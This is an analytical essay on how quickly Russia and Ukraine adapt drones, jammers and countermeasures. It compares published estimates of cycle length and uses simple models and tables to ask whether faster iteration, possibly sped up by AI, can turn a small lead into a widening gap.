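# AI and the speed of weapons adaptation: can a small lead in iteration become a widening gap?

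## What is a weapons adaptation cycle, and what is a compounding lead?

In 2023, the small attack drones at the front in Ukraine flew on a few standard radio frequencies. Engineers built jammers for those frequencies, drone makers switched to others, and jammer makers followed. By August 2025, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *A shield against FPV drones* (2025), Russian drones on one stretch of the front flew in three separate bands between 400 MHz and 2.3 GHz. One Ukrainian brigade had begun ordering jammers for frequencies the Russians had not yet switched to.

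Each turn of this exchange is an adaptation cycle, which runs from noticing a problem in combat to having a working change in the hands of troops. A countermeasure is a weapon, device, software change or tactic that cancels an enemy advantage. The unanswered period is the time between the first use of a new weapon or tactic and an effective countermeasure. Iteration speed is the number of cycles a side completes in a given time. Some cycles in this war take only weeks, which raises the question of whether the side with the higher iteration speed pulls steadily ahead or the enemy's countermeasures keep closing the gap. The question matters more with artificial intelligence, which could shorten the cycle if it helps engineers design weapons and write their software. A side that was slightly faster to begin with might then become much faster.

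Thomas Withington, an electronic warfare analyst at the Royal United Services Institute in London, takes the sceptical view. "Any advantage you get is temporary," he told Laichter and Moroziuk (2026) in *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, because a countermeasure always arrives eventually. He may well be right, but that doesn't settle how long an advantage lasts, or whether the faster side can introduce its next one before the last expires. The evidence so far comes from one war, in which both sides adapt.

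### Drones, jammers and interceptors

An FPV (first-person-view) drone is a small, cheap drone whose pilot sees through its camera. Crews often use it as a guided bomb. The pilot's commands travel on one radio frequency and the video comes back on another.

Electronic warfare means jamming, faking or locating an enemy's radio, radar and satellite-navigation signals, and protecting one's own. Jamming means transmitting on the enemy's frequency strongly enough that the receiver cannot recover the original signal. Spoofing means sending a false signal that the receiver accepts as genuine, such as a command that seems to come from a drone's pilot. Both depend on knowing the right frequency, so jamming crews work alongside electronic surveillance teams who search the spectrum for enemy transmissions. A front-line jammer that radiates in every direction typically protects a radius of 200 to 300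 metres. A directional antenna reaches several kilometres, but its operator has to know where the drone is. Some FPV drones are controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable instead of a radio link, so jamming has no effect on them.

The Shahed is a much larger, long-range one-way attack drone of Iranian design, which Russia builds as the Geran. The propeller version has a top speed of around 185 km/h, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones* (2026), while newer versions have jet engines. Ukraine counters the propeller version with interceptor drones, which are built to destroy other drones in flight, largely because they are cheap. Buchatskiy and Honcharuk (2026), in *Inside Ukraine's Battlefield Innovation Loop*, put a Shahed at about $20,000 and one Ukrainian interceptor, the Sting, at roughly $2,500, whereas anti-aircraft missiles cost orders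 of magnitude more than the Sting.

### The steps of a cycle

An adaptation cycle begins when someone notices that something has stopped working. An FPV pilot finds out at once because the screen shows that the link has gone, but a jamming crew may never find out. A Ukrainian jamming specialist told Ukrinform's *Electronic Warfare* that a crew cannot say with certainty whether it made a Shahed miss its target, although intercepted video sometimes offers a clue. The news must then reach someone who can act on it. Buchatskiy and Honcharuk, who work at a defence analytics centre in Kyiv, describe how a platoon commander near Kupiansk can send the maker of a ground robot a 15-second video of the failure through a messaging app. By contrast, the Russian army discouraged honest reports of failure and usually replaced or punished people it saw as having failed, according to a 2022 study cited by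 the retired Australian general Mick Ryan in *Adaptation for a New Geopolitical Era*.

Diagnosis comes next, and much of it means taking wreckage apart. After the 13th Khartiia Brigade was hit by a drone it could not jam, its specialists examined the radio chip and found that it supported every frequency from 300 to 1,100 MHz. Russian drones were then flying at 700 or 900 MHz, so the chip showed which other frequencies they could switch to. *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones* (Laichter, 2026) describes Ukrainian researchers studying a magnetometer they had found in a Geran drone a week or two earlier. A magnetometer measures the Earth's magnetic field, and a drone that can steer by that field depends less on the satellite signals that jammers disrupt.

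Somebody then has to design a change, which need not involve new equipment. A unit of Ukraine's 112th Territorial Defence Brigade learned that some Russian drones, when they lose their signal, turn back towards the last place where they had one. The unit now switches its jammer on and off, so that the drone goes back and forth until it runs out of fuel. Soldiers often make the first attempts at such changes. Berthelsen and Hartmann (2026), in *User Innovation in Military Drone Development*, found that front-line users on the Ukrainian side identify problems, experiment and produce early solutions, while firms concentrate on manufacturing them at scale. Their study rests on press coverage and published reports from a country that controls wartime information, as they acknowledge, so it probably covers more successes than failures.

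Testing can happen in a workshop near the front or on a company's own range. Buchatskiy and Honcharuk say the slower firms use their own ranges and pilots, in conditions unlike combat. A design that passes such a test may still fail in its first week of use, and then the cycle has to start again.

Production can delay a good idea longer than any other stage. The Ukrainian company Kvertus had a working design for a network of jammers and sensors that one operator could control along the whole 1,300 km front. It estimated that the network needed 6,000 jammers and 300 surveillance systems and would cost about $120 million. By August 2025 it had raised a tenth of the money. Distribution adds more delay, since a jammer for a trench weighs 20 to 50 kg and somebody has to carry it to the position, along with a generator and fuel.

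Even then, the change has no effect until its users know how to work it. Anatolii Khrapchynskyi of Piranha Tech, a Ukrainian jammer manufacturer, told Ukrainska Pravda that some soldiers hid antennas inside metal boxes or under nets, which blocked the signal. He said a soldier can learn to use the equipment in six days, but in 2025 the armed forces had no way to train everyone who needed it.

A software update can skip or shorten several of these steps. It needs no production run, because copying a file takes almost no work, and it can be distributed by download or cable. If the controls stay the same, users have little to learn. Developers still need to know what has gone wrong and why, and then design and test a fix. In Lenta.ru's *Российские военные нашли способы обхода украинских средств РЭБ* (2026), the chief of a Russian ground-robot crew described a process that takes about a week.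 Developers look at which frequency the Ukrainians are jamming, choose another, and rewrite the robot's firmware, the built-in software that controls its hardware.

Hardware also limits adaptation, because new firmware can retune a radio only within the range of its chip and antenna. Going beyond that range requires a new part. On a modular jammer, this means swapping one unit, but many drones have to be taken apart because manufacturers share no standard for connectors or frequency bands. TechRadar's *The second life of drones* attributes the short working lives of Ukrainian drones to this lack of standards.

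An adaptation that needs a new airframe has to go through every step of the cycle. Ukrainian makers designed their interceptors mainly for the propeller-driven Shahed, but Russia's jet-powered models fly faster, and no software update will let a slow interceptor catch them. In October 2026 manufacturers were racing to build new interceptors, according to ABC News' *Drones outpace Ukrainian defenses as manufacturers race to build new interceptors* (2026). This requires new designs, flight tests, production lines, deliveries and pilots who have practised at the higher speed. Two sides with equally good engineers can therefore have very different cycle times because one needs new code and the other needs a new aircraft.

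### Quick decisions and slow changes

Crews also respond to each other within a single fight. Russian drone crews switch frequency when they sense jamming, the specialist told Ukrinform, and the jamming crew then looks for the new channel. Both crews are using equipment they already have. The pilot picks from the frequencies the radio offers, and the next pilot to meet that jammer will have the same list. The response counts as an adaptation cycle only when engineers add frequencies to that list or build a radio for a different band, because those changes carry over to every later fight.

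The best-known account of quick decisions comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who developed it in briefings from the 1970s onwards. Boyd's loop, usually called the OODA loop, has four steps: observe what is happening, orient (make sense of it in the light of experience, training and culture), decide, and act. Each side then observes the result of its action, and the loop begins again. Boyd's slides in *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* start from air combat, where a fighter has an advantage if it can gain and lose energy more quickly than its opponent. They then generalise to any contest, arguing that a side wins by operating at a faster tempo than its adversary, or by getting inside the adversary's loop. The faster side gains because the situation changes before its opponent has understood it. Price (2023), in *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption*, describes how the slower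 side must then observe, orient and decide again while the faster side keeps the initiative.

Writers on military change often treat Boyd's loop and the adaptation cycle as the same thing. Ryan, for example, introduces the loop as the best-known adaptive cycle in military literature. They have some reason to do so, because both cycles run from noticing to acting and back again. Boyd also broadened his idea over the years. According to Price, it began as a decision cycle and became a model of how whole organisations adapt.

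The two still differ in how far the lessons must spread and how long the benefit lasts. A pilot's loop ends with the fight, and what the pilot learned may go no further, but institutional adaptation has to outlast the person who had the idea. *Mars Adapting* (Hoffman, 2021) describes it as acquiring knowledge, using it to change a unit's skills, and then sharing it with other units until it becomes normal practice. Most of the delays in the Ukrainian examples, from raising money to training operators, occur during that sharing, which is not a separate step in the four-step loop. A faster decision confuses the enemy only while the fight lasts, whereas a better radio keeps working until the enemy fields a countermeasure, even if the enemy already understands what has happened.

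Boyd's readers have also confused adapting well with moving fast. Tremblay (2015), in *Shaping and Adapting*, a US Marine Corps research paper, complains that Boyd's ideas have become a cult of absolute speed, when effectiveness and speed relative to the opponent matter more. A passage quoted in TaoSecurity's *Not So Fast! Boyd OODA Looping Is More Than Speed* (2015) describes a commander who reacts very fast but is constantly surprised, and who has therefore learned nothing. Similarly, a weapons manufacturer that issues new firmware every week, each time for a band that the enemy already jams, has completed no adaptation cycles, because none of its changes worked.

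### Three things people call a lead

People who say that one side leads in drones may mean that it has better weapons today, that it completes its cycles faster, or that its cycles are getting shorter because each improvement helps to produce the next one sooner. These claims have very different consequences. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that side A has five useful improvements that side B lacks, and that B adds 20 a year throughout.

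| What A has | Gap at the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better weapons only: A also adds 20 a year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A faster cycle: A adds 24 a year | 5 | 9 | 13 | 17 |
| A cycle that speeds up: A adds 24, then 36, then 54 | 5 | 9 | 25 | 59 |

The gap stays the same if A only has better weapons, while a faster cycle widens it by four improvements every year. The widening accelerates only in the last row, where A has a compounding lead, meaning a lead that grows because being ahead makes further progress faster. If A speeds up only because an ally sends more money each year, the gap widens in the same way, but the lead is not compounding and stops growing when the money stops.

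The lead in the table is an idea lead, the number of improvements that one side has and the other lacks. A clock-time lead is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present position. At 20 improvements a year, B needs three months to make up a gap of five and almost three years to make up a gap of 59. The clock-time lead can shrink even when the idea lead stays the same. If B doubles its pace, it needs only about six weeks to make up a gap of five.

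In a real war, unlike in the table, a countermeasure can cancel an improvement, and B can copy one from a captured drone. Whether the gap keeps growing depends on how often these things happen. Both sides can also get faster at adapting, and if they speed up equally, neither gains a lead from it. *Adaptation War*, a report from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, finds that Ukraine and Russia have both become faster at learning since 2022.

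The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the most extreme kind of lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other advantages large enough to allow complete world domination. A few weeks' head start in drone radios is far too small to qualify. It could grow into such an advantage only if it compounded for long enough, and in many areas besides radios, before the other side caught up.

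## How quickly do Russia and Ukraine change their weapons?

In September 2026 Maria Berlinska, who heads the Ukrainian project Victory Drones, said that technology at the front can change within several months, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months*. Others who know the war well have said eight weeks, two weeks or a couple of days. Much of the disagreement arises because they were counting different things. Following the front-line contest between drones and jammers from the beginning helps show what each was counting.

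Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army Research Centre, gives the fullest account of the later stages. It draws on interviews with 38 people, all Ukrainian or Australian citizens, including Ukrainian soldiers and weapons makers and Australian officials and drone specialists. Its information on Russian weapons therefore comes from Russia's opponents and from published reports.

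### From the Bayraktar to the FPV drone

When the full-scale invasion began in February 2022, Ukraine's best-known drone was the Bayraktar TB2, a large Turkish-made military aircraft armed with guided bombs. By late 2023 hobby quadcopters and FPV drones had largely replaced it, according to Breaking Defense's *‘They’re also learning’* (2023), a report from an electronic warfare conference. It is hard to say when this happened or which countermeasure was responsible. A large drone is an easier target for radar and missiles than a quadcopter, and each loss costs far more, so better air defences and competition from cheaper drones probably both contributed to the TB2's decline.

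FPV drones let small units hit vehicles and trenches precisely, which mattered most to Ukraine when it was short of artillery shells. In 2023 they mainly received commands on two bands, 868 and 915 MHz, and sent back analogue video. A soldier who tuned a portable receiver to the video channel could see what the pilot saw and work out where the drone was heading. Jamming was also fairly easy because there were few frequencies to cover. One of Molloy's interviewees recalled that a 20-watt module could be enough in 2022 and 2023.

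### More frequencies and stronger jammers

As drone makers switched frequencies between 2024 and 2025, the control bands spread down to 300–400 MHz and up to 1,200 MHz. A jammer that tried to cover the whole range became much weaker on each frequency. For example, a 50-watt jammer that spread its power evenly over 50 MHz would emit one watt per megahertz. Over the 900 MHz between 300 and 1,200 MHz, it would emit about 0.06 watts per megahertz, one eighteenth as much. In open air a signal weakens with the square of the distance, so the jammer would reach only about a quarter as far.

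Jammer makers responded by increasing power. Molloy was told that by 2026 anything below roughly 50 watts per channel was often not worth using, and one Ukrainian manufacturer was building jammers of about 100 watts per channel for frequencies from 100 MHz up to 6 or 7 GHz. Jammers this powerful need large batteries or another power source. A few firms were trying to save power with jammers that first listen for the drone's frequency and then transmit only there.

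Frequency hopping makes jamming harder. The drone and its controller change channel repeatedly in an order that both know, so by the time a jammer finds the right channel, they may have left it. Digital video links with hopping also made it harder for soldiers to watch the enemy's drone video. Some responses needed no new equipment. Ukrainian pilots noticed that a Russian jammer called Shtora transmitted for 15 seconds and then paused, and they learned to exploit the pauses.

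One interviewee said that when Ukraine used a particular frequency for a number of drones, Russia would notice and block it within a couple of days. The interviewee was relying on personal anecdotes and published reports, and blocking one frequency is a small part of the problem. In mid-2026, much of the front still had too few jammers to cover the whole range of frequencies. A frequency could therefore be useless in front of one brigade but still work a few kilometres away, so the advantage it gave did not end everywhere on the same date.

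### Satellite navigation and antennas with more elements

Guided shells and long-range drones navigate by satellite signals, which are very weak by the time they reach the ground and so are easy to jam. The best-known figures on how fast jamming can ruin a weapon concern Excalibur, an American artillery shell guided by GPS. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress in March 2024 that 70% of these shells hit their targets when Ukraine first used them, and only 6% after six weeks. *The peak efficiency of a new weapon system*, a 2024 post on the blog Isegoria, quotes his statement, in which he also said that a new weapon is at its peak for only about two weeks before countermeasures emerge. Excalibur's measured decline is not enough to establish that rule of thumb for new weapons in general.

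A jam-resistant antenna combines the signals from several small antennas, called elements. Electronics add these signals together with slight delays, chosen so that anything from the jammer's direction cancels out while the satellite signals can still be received. An antenna with N elements can block up to N − 1 directions at once. Four elements can block three jammers and 16 can block 15, so the defender has to place many more jammers around the drone's route.

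Russia has fitted such antennas mainly to its Shahed drones. Molloy reports that the antennas often had four to six channels in 2023, and that most had at least 12 by 2026. In *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, Anokhin (2026) names 16-element antennas as one reason more of these drones hit their targets in 2025. Anokhin also lists targets closer to the front and live video links that let operators steer around defences, but the statistics do not show how much each of the three contributed. At the front, satellite signals are often unusable, so FPV pilots steer by camera.

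### Drones on a cable

The biggest change removed the radio link. A fibre-optic drone carries a spool of glass fibre about as thick as a hair, which unwinds behind it as it flies. Commands and video travel through the fibre as light, so radio detectors cannot pick up the drone. It can also fly down a stairwell or into a basement, where an ordinary FPV drone would lose contact with its pilot. However, the fibre canister weighs up to 5 kg, so the drone can carry less explosive, and the fibre catches on branches in woodland.

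Ukrainian engineers demonstrated fibre-optic drones to the military as early as 2022, but it showed no interest, the radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov told the BBC in an interview cited by Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine scrambles to counter new Russian fiber optic drone threat* (2024). Cost was a major reason, as a 10 km spool was priced at around $3,000, nearly ten times as much as a standard FPV drone.

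In March 2024 Ukrainian soldiers found a Russian FPV drone with a 10 km coil of optical fibre (Militarnyi, *Russian troops used an “advanced” FPV drone*, 2024). Molloy dates the discovery to 7 March and says that Ukrainians replicated the capability a week later. Russian accounts date the first combat use of the Prince Vandal of Novgorod model to 13 August 2024, in Russia's Kursk region. The two dates could both be right if the March drone was an experiment and regular use began in August. *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* (Sutea, 2026) also places the first use at scale in August 2024. Ukrainian troops had just crossed into Kursk and depended on a single supply route, which Russian crews attacked with the new drones until the Ukrainians withdrew in March 2025.

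Ukraine had a working copy of the fibre-optic drone in a week, perhaps because its engineers had already built such drones, but adoption took longer. The Defence Ministry demonstrated fibre-optic drones to commanders on 26 December 2024, more than nine months after the discovery. It approved nearly 40 models in the first months of 2025, about 15 of them in April, according to *Ukraine Rolls Out 40 Fiber-Optic Drone Models Immune to Russian Electronic Warfare* (Khomenko, 2025). By June the number had passed 60, according to *Over 60 Types of “Fiber-Optic” Drones Approved for Service* (Ukrainian Military Pages, 2025).

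Approval alone put few drones in soldiers' hands. Roche's *A Revolution in Drone Warfare* quotes a captain near Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine, who said in the spring of 2025 that the only Ukrainian fibre-optic drones there were ones that units had built themselves. It also quotes the chief engineer of a drone company, who said that the design was simple enough but production was hard to expand, and who expected to catch up within a few months. Sutea considers the contest roughly even by mid-2025, with Ukraine ahead in some respects. Yet Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) still reported shortages and uneven quality the following January, when fibre-optic drones made up no more than 15% of all drones on the line of contact. Sutea's judgement rests largely on designs and range, whereas soldiers were complaining about numbers and reliability, and on those Ukraine's delay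 was well over a year.

Copying the drone also did nothing to stop the Russian ones. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations Are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* quotes a Ukrainian serviceman who said in late July 2025 that Russian drones were hitting two or three vehicles a day on one highway near Pokrovsk, forcing soldiers to carry supplies on foot. Defenders have used shotguns, nets, barriers and camouflage, which work some of the time, particularly in woods, where pilots have to fly slowly to protect the fibre. Ukrainian units also began hunting the drones with interceptors. Mick Ryan, writing for the Lowy Institute, says that Russian crews soon responded by flying higher, repainting their drones and taking evasive action.

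In February 2026 Sutea still found no reliable general defence against fibre-optic drones. By then their range had grown from 10 km to a typical 15–25 km, with reports of 40 km and more. These drones have therefore gone more than two years without an electronic countermeasure, and their limits come mostly from the user's own side. The Institute for the Study of War reported a Ukrainian brigade's observation that Russian forces near Kharkiv still relied largely on radio-controlled drones because they lacked trained operators. The Kyiv Independent reported that the price of cable rose steeply in 2026.

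### Guidance for the last few seconds

A drone can also get past a jammer by finishing the attack without its pilot. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and a small computer on the drone keeps the target in the centre of the picture and steers towards it if the link fails. The computer only has to steer briefly, because an FPV drone diving at 180 km/h takes six seconds to cross the 300 metres that a trench jammer protects.

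Both sides have fielded some drones of this kind, though Molloy's evidence on how well they work is inconsistent. The study cites reports that automatic vehicle recognition helped raise the share of successful final attacks from about 30% early in the war to about 70% by 2024, but it also calls such guidance immature and unreliable at scale. One interviewee said that a drone that has lost its video can keep flying towards a marked point only if the target stays still. The 70% figure may well come from good crews working in good conditions. There is no published date for a countermeasure, and the jammer's owner can still move, hide or shoot.

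### A change of camera

An advantage can also end without any change to radios. In October 2025 Russian vehicles began attacking under thick fog, which blinded the daylight cameras on most Ukrainian drones. Ukrainian units then fitted a large share of their drones with thermal cameras, which detect heat and can see through fog, according to David Axe, a journalist writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). Russian advances peaked at about 70 square kilometres a day at the start of December and fell to about 10 by the end of the month.

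This gives roughly two months without a countermeasure. The timing fits Axe's explanation, but Russian losses were also very heavy that December, so the cameras may be only part of the cause. Thermal cameras already existed, and Ukraine needed only to buy and fit more of them.

| Change | Russia fielded it | Ukraine fielded it | Time to an effective countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayraktar TB2 | Not used | By February 2022 | No reliable date; largely replaced by late 2023 |
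| FPV drones on two control bands | By 2023 | By 2023 | No exact date; jammers were in use by 2023 |
| Wider range of control frequencies | 2024–2025 | 2024–2025 | A couple of days for one frequency, by one estimate; coverage of the full range still incomplete in mid-2026 |
| Excalibur guided shell | Not used | No start date given | Six weeks |
| Antennas with 12 to 16 elements | By 2025 | No date published | No date published |
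| Fibre-optic drones | March 2024; at scale from August 2024 | Demonstrated in 2022; approved in numbers from early 2025 | No electronic countermeasure after more than two years; partial physical defences |
| Onboard guidance for the final approach | Small numbers by mid-2026 | By 2024 | No date published |
| Vehicle attacks under fog | October 2025 | Not applicable | About two months |

### What the estimates count

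The times in the table range from days to years, which is a reason to distrust any single figure for the length of the cycle. The published estimates are as follows.

| Who gave it | When | Estimate | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blythe Crawford, Royal Air Force | 2023 | Eight weeks | Time between one version of a product and the next | Breaking Defense |
| Iaroslav Kalinin, Ukrainian reserve officer and entrepreneur | 2023 | Two months | Time until a drone is obsolete | Breaking Defense |
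| Daniel Patt, Hudson Institute | March 2024 | About two weeks | Time a new weapon stays at its peak | Isegoria |
| Samuel Bendett, CNA think tank | Summer 2025 | Two weeks to three months | Development of new drones and defences | CEPA |
| David Kirichenko, war correspondent | Summer 2025 | A few months, at times a few weeks | Adaptation and countermeasure | CEPA |
| Artem Moroz, Brave1, Ukraine's state defence technology platform | 2024–2026 | Three to six months | Useful life of the most advanced technologies | Molloy |
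| Oleksandra Molloy | 2026 | A week to about three months | New solutions and significant modifications | Molloy |
| Oleksandra Molloy | 2026 | 30 to 40 days | New capability and the enemy's countermeasure | Molloy |
| Maria Berlinska, Victory Drones | September 2026 | Several months | Change in front-line technology generally | UNITED24 Media |

Crawford and Kalinin gave nearly the same number at the same conference, but Crawford meant how often a manufacturer must issue an update, and Kalinin meant how long a drone remains useful. These can differ greatly. If a firm improves its drone every four weeks and the basic design lasts four months, one person can truthfully report a four-week cycle and another a four-month cycle.

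The figures are all impressions from experienced people rather than results from a systematic dataset. Some of these people were arguing that Western armies should buy weapons faster, which gave them a reason to emphasize the shortest estimates. The figures are also quoted loosely. For example, Axe's article for CEPA says that analysts put the cycle at just a few weeks, but also that the war moves 12 times faster than an American cycle of three or four years, which implies a cycle of three or four months.

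Molloy's study is better documented than a remark at a conference, but it looked for recurring themes in what people said and did not log when each weapon appeared and when it stopped working. Its "24-6-6" scheme is a recommendation, not a measurement. It calls for the Australian military to adjust tactics daily, upgrade hardware and software every six weeks, and renew whole capabilities every six months.

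Estimates of this kind also tend to leave out the advantages that last longest, because they are based only on weapons that have already been countered. If the enemy counters five of six new weapons in a month each, and the sixth is still uncountered after 27 months, the average for the finished cases is one month. Including the sixth would raise the average to more than five months, even if its countermeasure arrived tomorrow. Fibre-optic drones are a real example of the sixth weapon, so "a few weeks" does not describe them.

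The short estimates are still believable for the most common changes. New frequencies appear far more often than new kinds of drone, so someone who works with radios every day will see many short cycles and very few long ones.

### Why some changes take days and others a year

A crew can retune a radio in minutes if the hardware allows it, but the Russian firmware rewrites described earlier took about a week. According to Molloy, hardware changes made through Brave1 take two to four weeks, and major modifications to Ukraine's long-range strike drones take four to six weeks, with smaller changes in between.

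A new type of aircraft takes longer still, and even a heavier load, such as a spool of fibre, may require a bigger frame and stronger motors. One of Molloy's interviewees estimated that a system that would take three or four years to build in peacetime can be built in a year during a war. Fibre-optic drones also required a new supply of fibre. Russia has its own plant in Saransk, while Ukraine depends on cable from China, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor, in *Drone Warfare in Ukraine*.

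Official purchasing delays even existing designs. Drones often reach Ukrainian units six months after the ministry orders them. By then the frequencies have changed, so technical teams in the brigades take the drones apart and rebuild them, which takes much less than six months.

Iteration speed is defined by counting completed adaptation cycles, which gives all these changes equal weight. If Ukraine had retuned its radios every week from the discovery of the Russian fibre-optic drone in March 2024 until the end of that year, it would have completed more than 40 cycles. None of them would have stopped the drone, because it is controlled through a cable rather than by radio.

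## When does faster iteration widen a lead, and when does the gap stop growing?

A simple starting model assumes that every adaptation cycle produces one improvement of equal value, which is not true of real weapons. In this example, side A completes a cycle every four weeks and side B every six. These numbers are illustrative and do not describe Russia or Ukraine.

After a year A has made 13 improvements and B about 8.7, so A leads by 4.3. A leads by 8.7 after two years and by 13 after three. The gap grows in a straight line because A gains one twelfth of an improvement (1/4 − 1/6) on B every week. A constant difference in speed is therefore enough for A to pull steadily ahead, provided B never copies A, being ahead does not speed A up, and no improvement stops working. In real wars, at least the first and last of these conditions fail.

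### Copying

Now suppose that B copies 10% of the gap each week, for example by taking captured drones apart. While the gap is small, B finds little to copy and A pulls ahead. As the gap grows, B copies more each week. When the gap reaches about 0.8 improvements, B gains as much from copying as A gains from its shorter cycle, and the gap stops growing. Most of the growth happens within the first 20 weeks.

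A stays ahead permanently, but by less than one improvement. Copying lets B advance as fast as A, by one improvement every four weeks, even though B's own engineers still need six weeks per cycle.

The ceiling equals the weekly difference in speed divided by the copying rate. If B copies only 5% of the gap each week, the ceiling doubles to 1.7. If A instead halves its cycle to two weeks, the ceiling rises to 3.3, four times the original. Speeding up further can therefore widen A's lead considerably, but the gap still levels off.

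### A lead that feeds itself

Being ahead may also make A faster. Drones that reach more targets bring back more video, for instance, and engineers can use it to improve the guidance software. Let g be the gap in improvements and g′ the amount by which it changes each week. Then

g′ = D + (r − d)g

where D is the difference in speed when the sides are level, d is the share of the gap that B copies each week, and r is the feedback, meaning the extra improvements per week that A makes for each improvement it is ahead. If the sides start level and r and d differ, the gap after t weeks is D/(r − d) × (e^((r − d)t) − 1). The table uses a D of one twelfth throughout.

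| Feedback and copying | Gap after 10 weeks | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.8 | 4.3 | 8.7 | 13 |
| Copying at 10%, no feedback | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Copying at 10%, feedback at 8% | 0.8 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Copying at 10%, feedback at 12% | 0.9 | 7.6 | 29 | 90 |

The gap grows without limit only if r exceeds d. With feedback at 8%, it levels off at about 4.2 improvements, and at 12% it never levels off. Doubling D would double every number in the table, but it would not make a gap that levels off grow without limit.

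For months, an observer may be unable to tell a lead that will soon stop growing from one that will keep widening. In the last two rows, the gaps after ten weeks are 0.76 and 0.92 improvements, and nobody can measure a lead in drone technology precisely enough to distinguish them.

Whether a head start grows or shrinks also depends on how r compares with d. If two equally fast sides start five improvements apart, with copying at 10% and no feedback, the gap halves about every seven weeks. If r exceeds d, the gap grows even though neither side is inherently faster.

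Feedback of 12% is also a strong effect. A normally makes a quarter of an improvement per week. Being one improvement ahead would raise that to 0.37, which shortens its cycle from four weeks to 2.7. With the one-year lead of 7.6 improvements, A would complete a cycle every six days, and with the two-year lead of 29 it would need less than two days. No army could build, distribute and learn to use new weapons at that pace. In practice, r would fall as the cycle approached the time these steps take, and the gap would level off once r dropped below d. A compounding lead in weapons is therefore more likely to be temporary than permanent, but even a year or two of compounding could cover most of a war.

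### When copying gets harder

The equation assumes that B can copy a tenth of the gap however wide the gap becomes, which favors B. If B instead has only enough engineers to copy one improvement every 20 weeks, A's lead grows by about 1.7 improvements a year indefinitely, even without feedback.

Economists have studied a more severe version of this problem in national productivity. *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (Benhabib and Spiegel, 2002) compares two assumptions about how a follower catches up. Under the first, which Nelson and Phelps proposed in 1966, a follower copies faster the further behind it falls, so it always settles at a fixed fraction of the leader's level. Under the second, a larger gap also makes the leader's technology harder to adopt, so a follower keeps up only if its catch-up rate exceeds the difference between the leader's rate of innovation and its own.

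In an invented example, the leader innovates at 10% a year and the follower at 4%. With a catch-up rate of 8%, the follower settles at 57% of the leader's level under the first assumption and at 25% under the second. With a catch-up rate of 5%, the follower still settles at 45% under the first assumption, but under the second its share of the leader's level keeps shrinking towards zero. Data from 84 countries between 1960 and 1995 fitted the second assumption better.

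Those rates concern schooling and productivity, so they are no guide to the speed of copying in war, but the threshold could still apply to weapons. Ukraine copied the Russian fibre-optic drone in a week but needed more than a year to make enough of them, and capturing a drone does little to relieve a shortage of fibre. If new weapons come to depend more on factories, training data or special chips, d could fall just as the gap widens.

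### Leads that arise by chance

A gap can widen by chance even when neither side is faster. Suppose a coin toss decides which side makes each improvement. The typical gap after n tosses is the square root of n, so it tends to grow. In the original example, A and B together make about 22 improvements in a year, and chance alone would typically leave them 4.7 apart, slightly more than the 4.3 produced by A's real advantage in speed. After four years, speed produces a gap of 17 and chance typically only about nine, so it takes several years of data to tell the two apart.

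*Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks* (Johnson, Carran and colleagues, 2011) applied this idea to Afghanistan and Iraq, treating each province as a race between insurgents and coalition forces. The insurgents' lead can't be observed directly, so the paper inferred it from the days on which insurgents killed at least one coalition soldier, assuming that such days come more often as the lead grows.

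In the model, the insurgents' lead grows as n^b, where n is the number of fatal days so far. If the coalition counters every advance, b is close to 0 and the lead stays near zero. If the lead rises or falls at random, as if by coin toss, b is 0.5. If the coalition counters nothing, b is 1 and the lead grows in a straight line. A b above 1 means that the insurgents are accelerating. After 100 fatal days, a province with a b of 0.5 would have fatal days 10 times as often as at the beginning, and one with a b of 1 would have them 100 times as often.

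The provinces' values were scattered widely around 0.5, and a few were above 1. The insurgents' lead in a typical province therefore grew, but much more slowly than it would have without countermeasures. The few provinces above 1 are the closest thing in these data to a compounding lead.

This probably overstates how well the insurgents did. Only about half the provinces had enough fatal days for the researchers to fit a curve, and their theory implies that the coalition was ahead in most of the others. The insurgents' leads also did not last everywhere. In Iraq, the intervals between fatal days began to lengthen again around the time of the American troop surge. In Afghanistan, later fatal days tended to come further apart than the early pattern predicted, which Johnson and colleagues take as a sign that the coalition was getting better at disrupting attacks.

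### Countermeasures

So far we have assumed that every improvement keeps its value forever. In war, the enemy finds ways to counter many of them, so a more useful measure may be the share of time in which a side has at least one advantage the enemy cannot yet counter.

If A fields a new weapon every 12 weeks and B needs six weeks to find a countermeasure to each one, A has an unanswered advantage half the time. In general, A's share of the time is B's response time divided by the interval between A's new weapons, as long as the response time is shorter than that interval.

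| Change | New weapon every | Countermeasure after | Share of time with an unanswered advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 weeks | 6 weeks | 50% |
| Both sides double their speed | 6 weeks | 3 weeks | 50% |
| Only A doubles its speed | 6 weeks | 6 weeks | 100% |
| Only B doubles its speed | 12 weeks | 3 weeks | 25% |

When only A speeds up, the share of time it has an advantage rises smoothly, but the effect on B can be abrupt. If B takes six weeks to counter each weapon and A introduces one every seven weeks, B has a week's pause before the next weapon arrives, which it might use to resupply or rotate its troops. When A introduces one every six weeks, that pause disappears. If A goes faster still, B has to work on countering two weapons at once, which may slow its response to both.

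The threshold is this sharp only because both sides keep to a fixed schedule. If A's weapons arrive at random, averaging one every 12 weeks, some arrive before the previous one has been countered and others come after long gaps. A then has an unanswered advantage about 39% of the time. Doubling A's speed raises that to 63%, compared with 100% on a fixed schedule.

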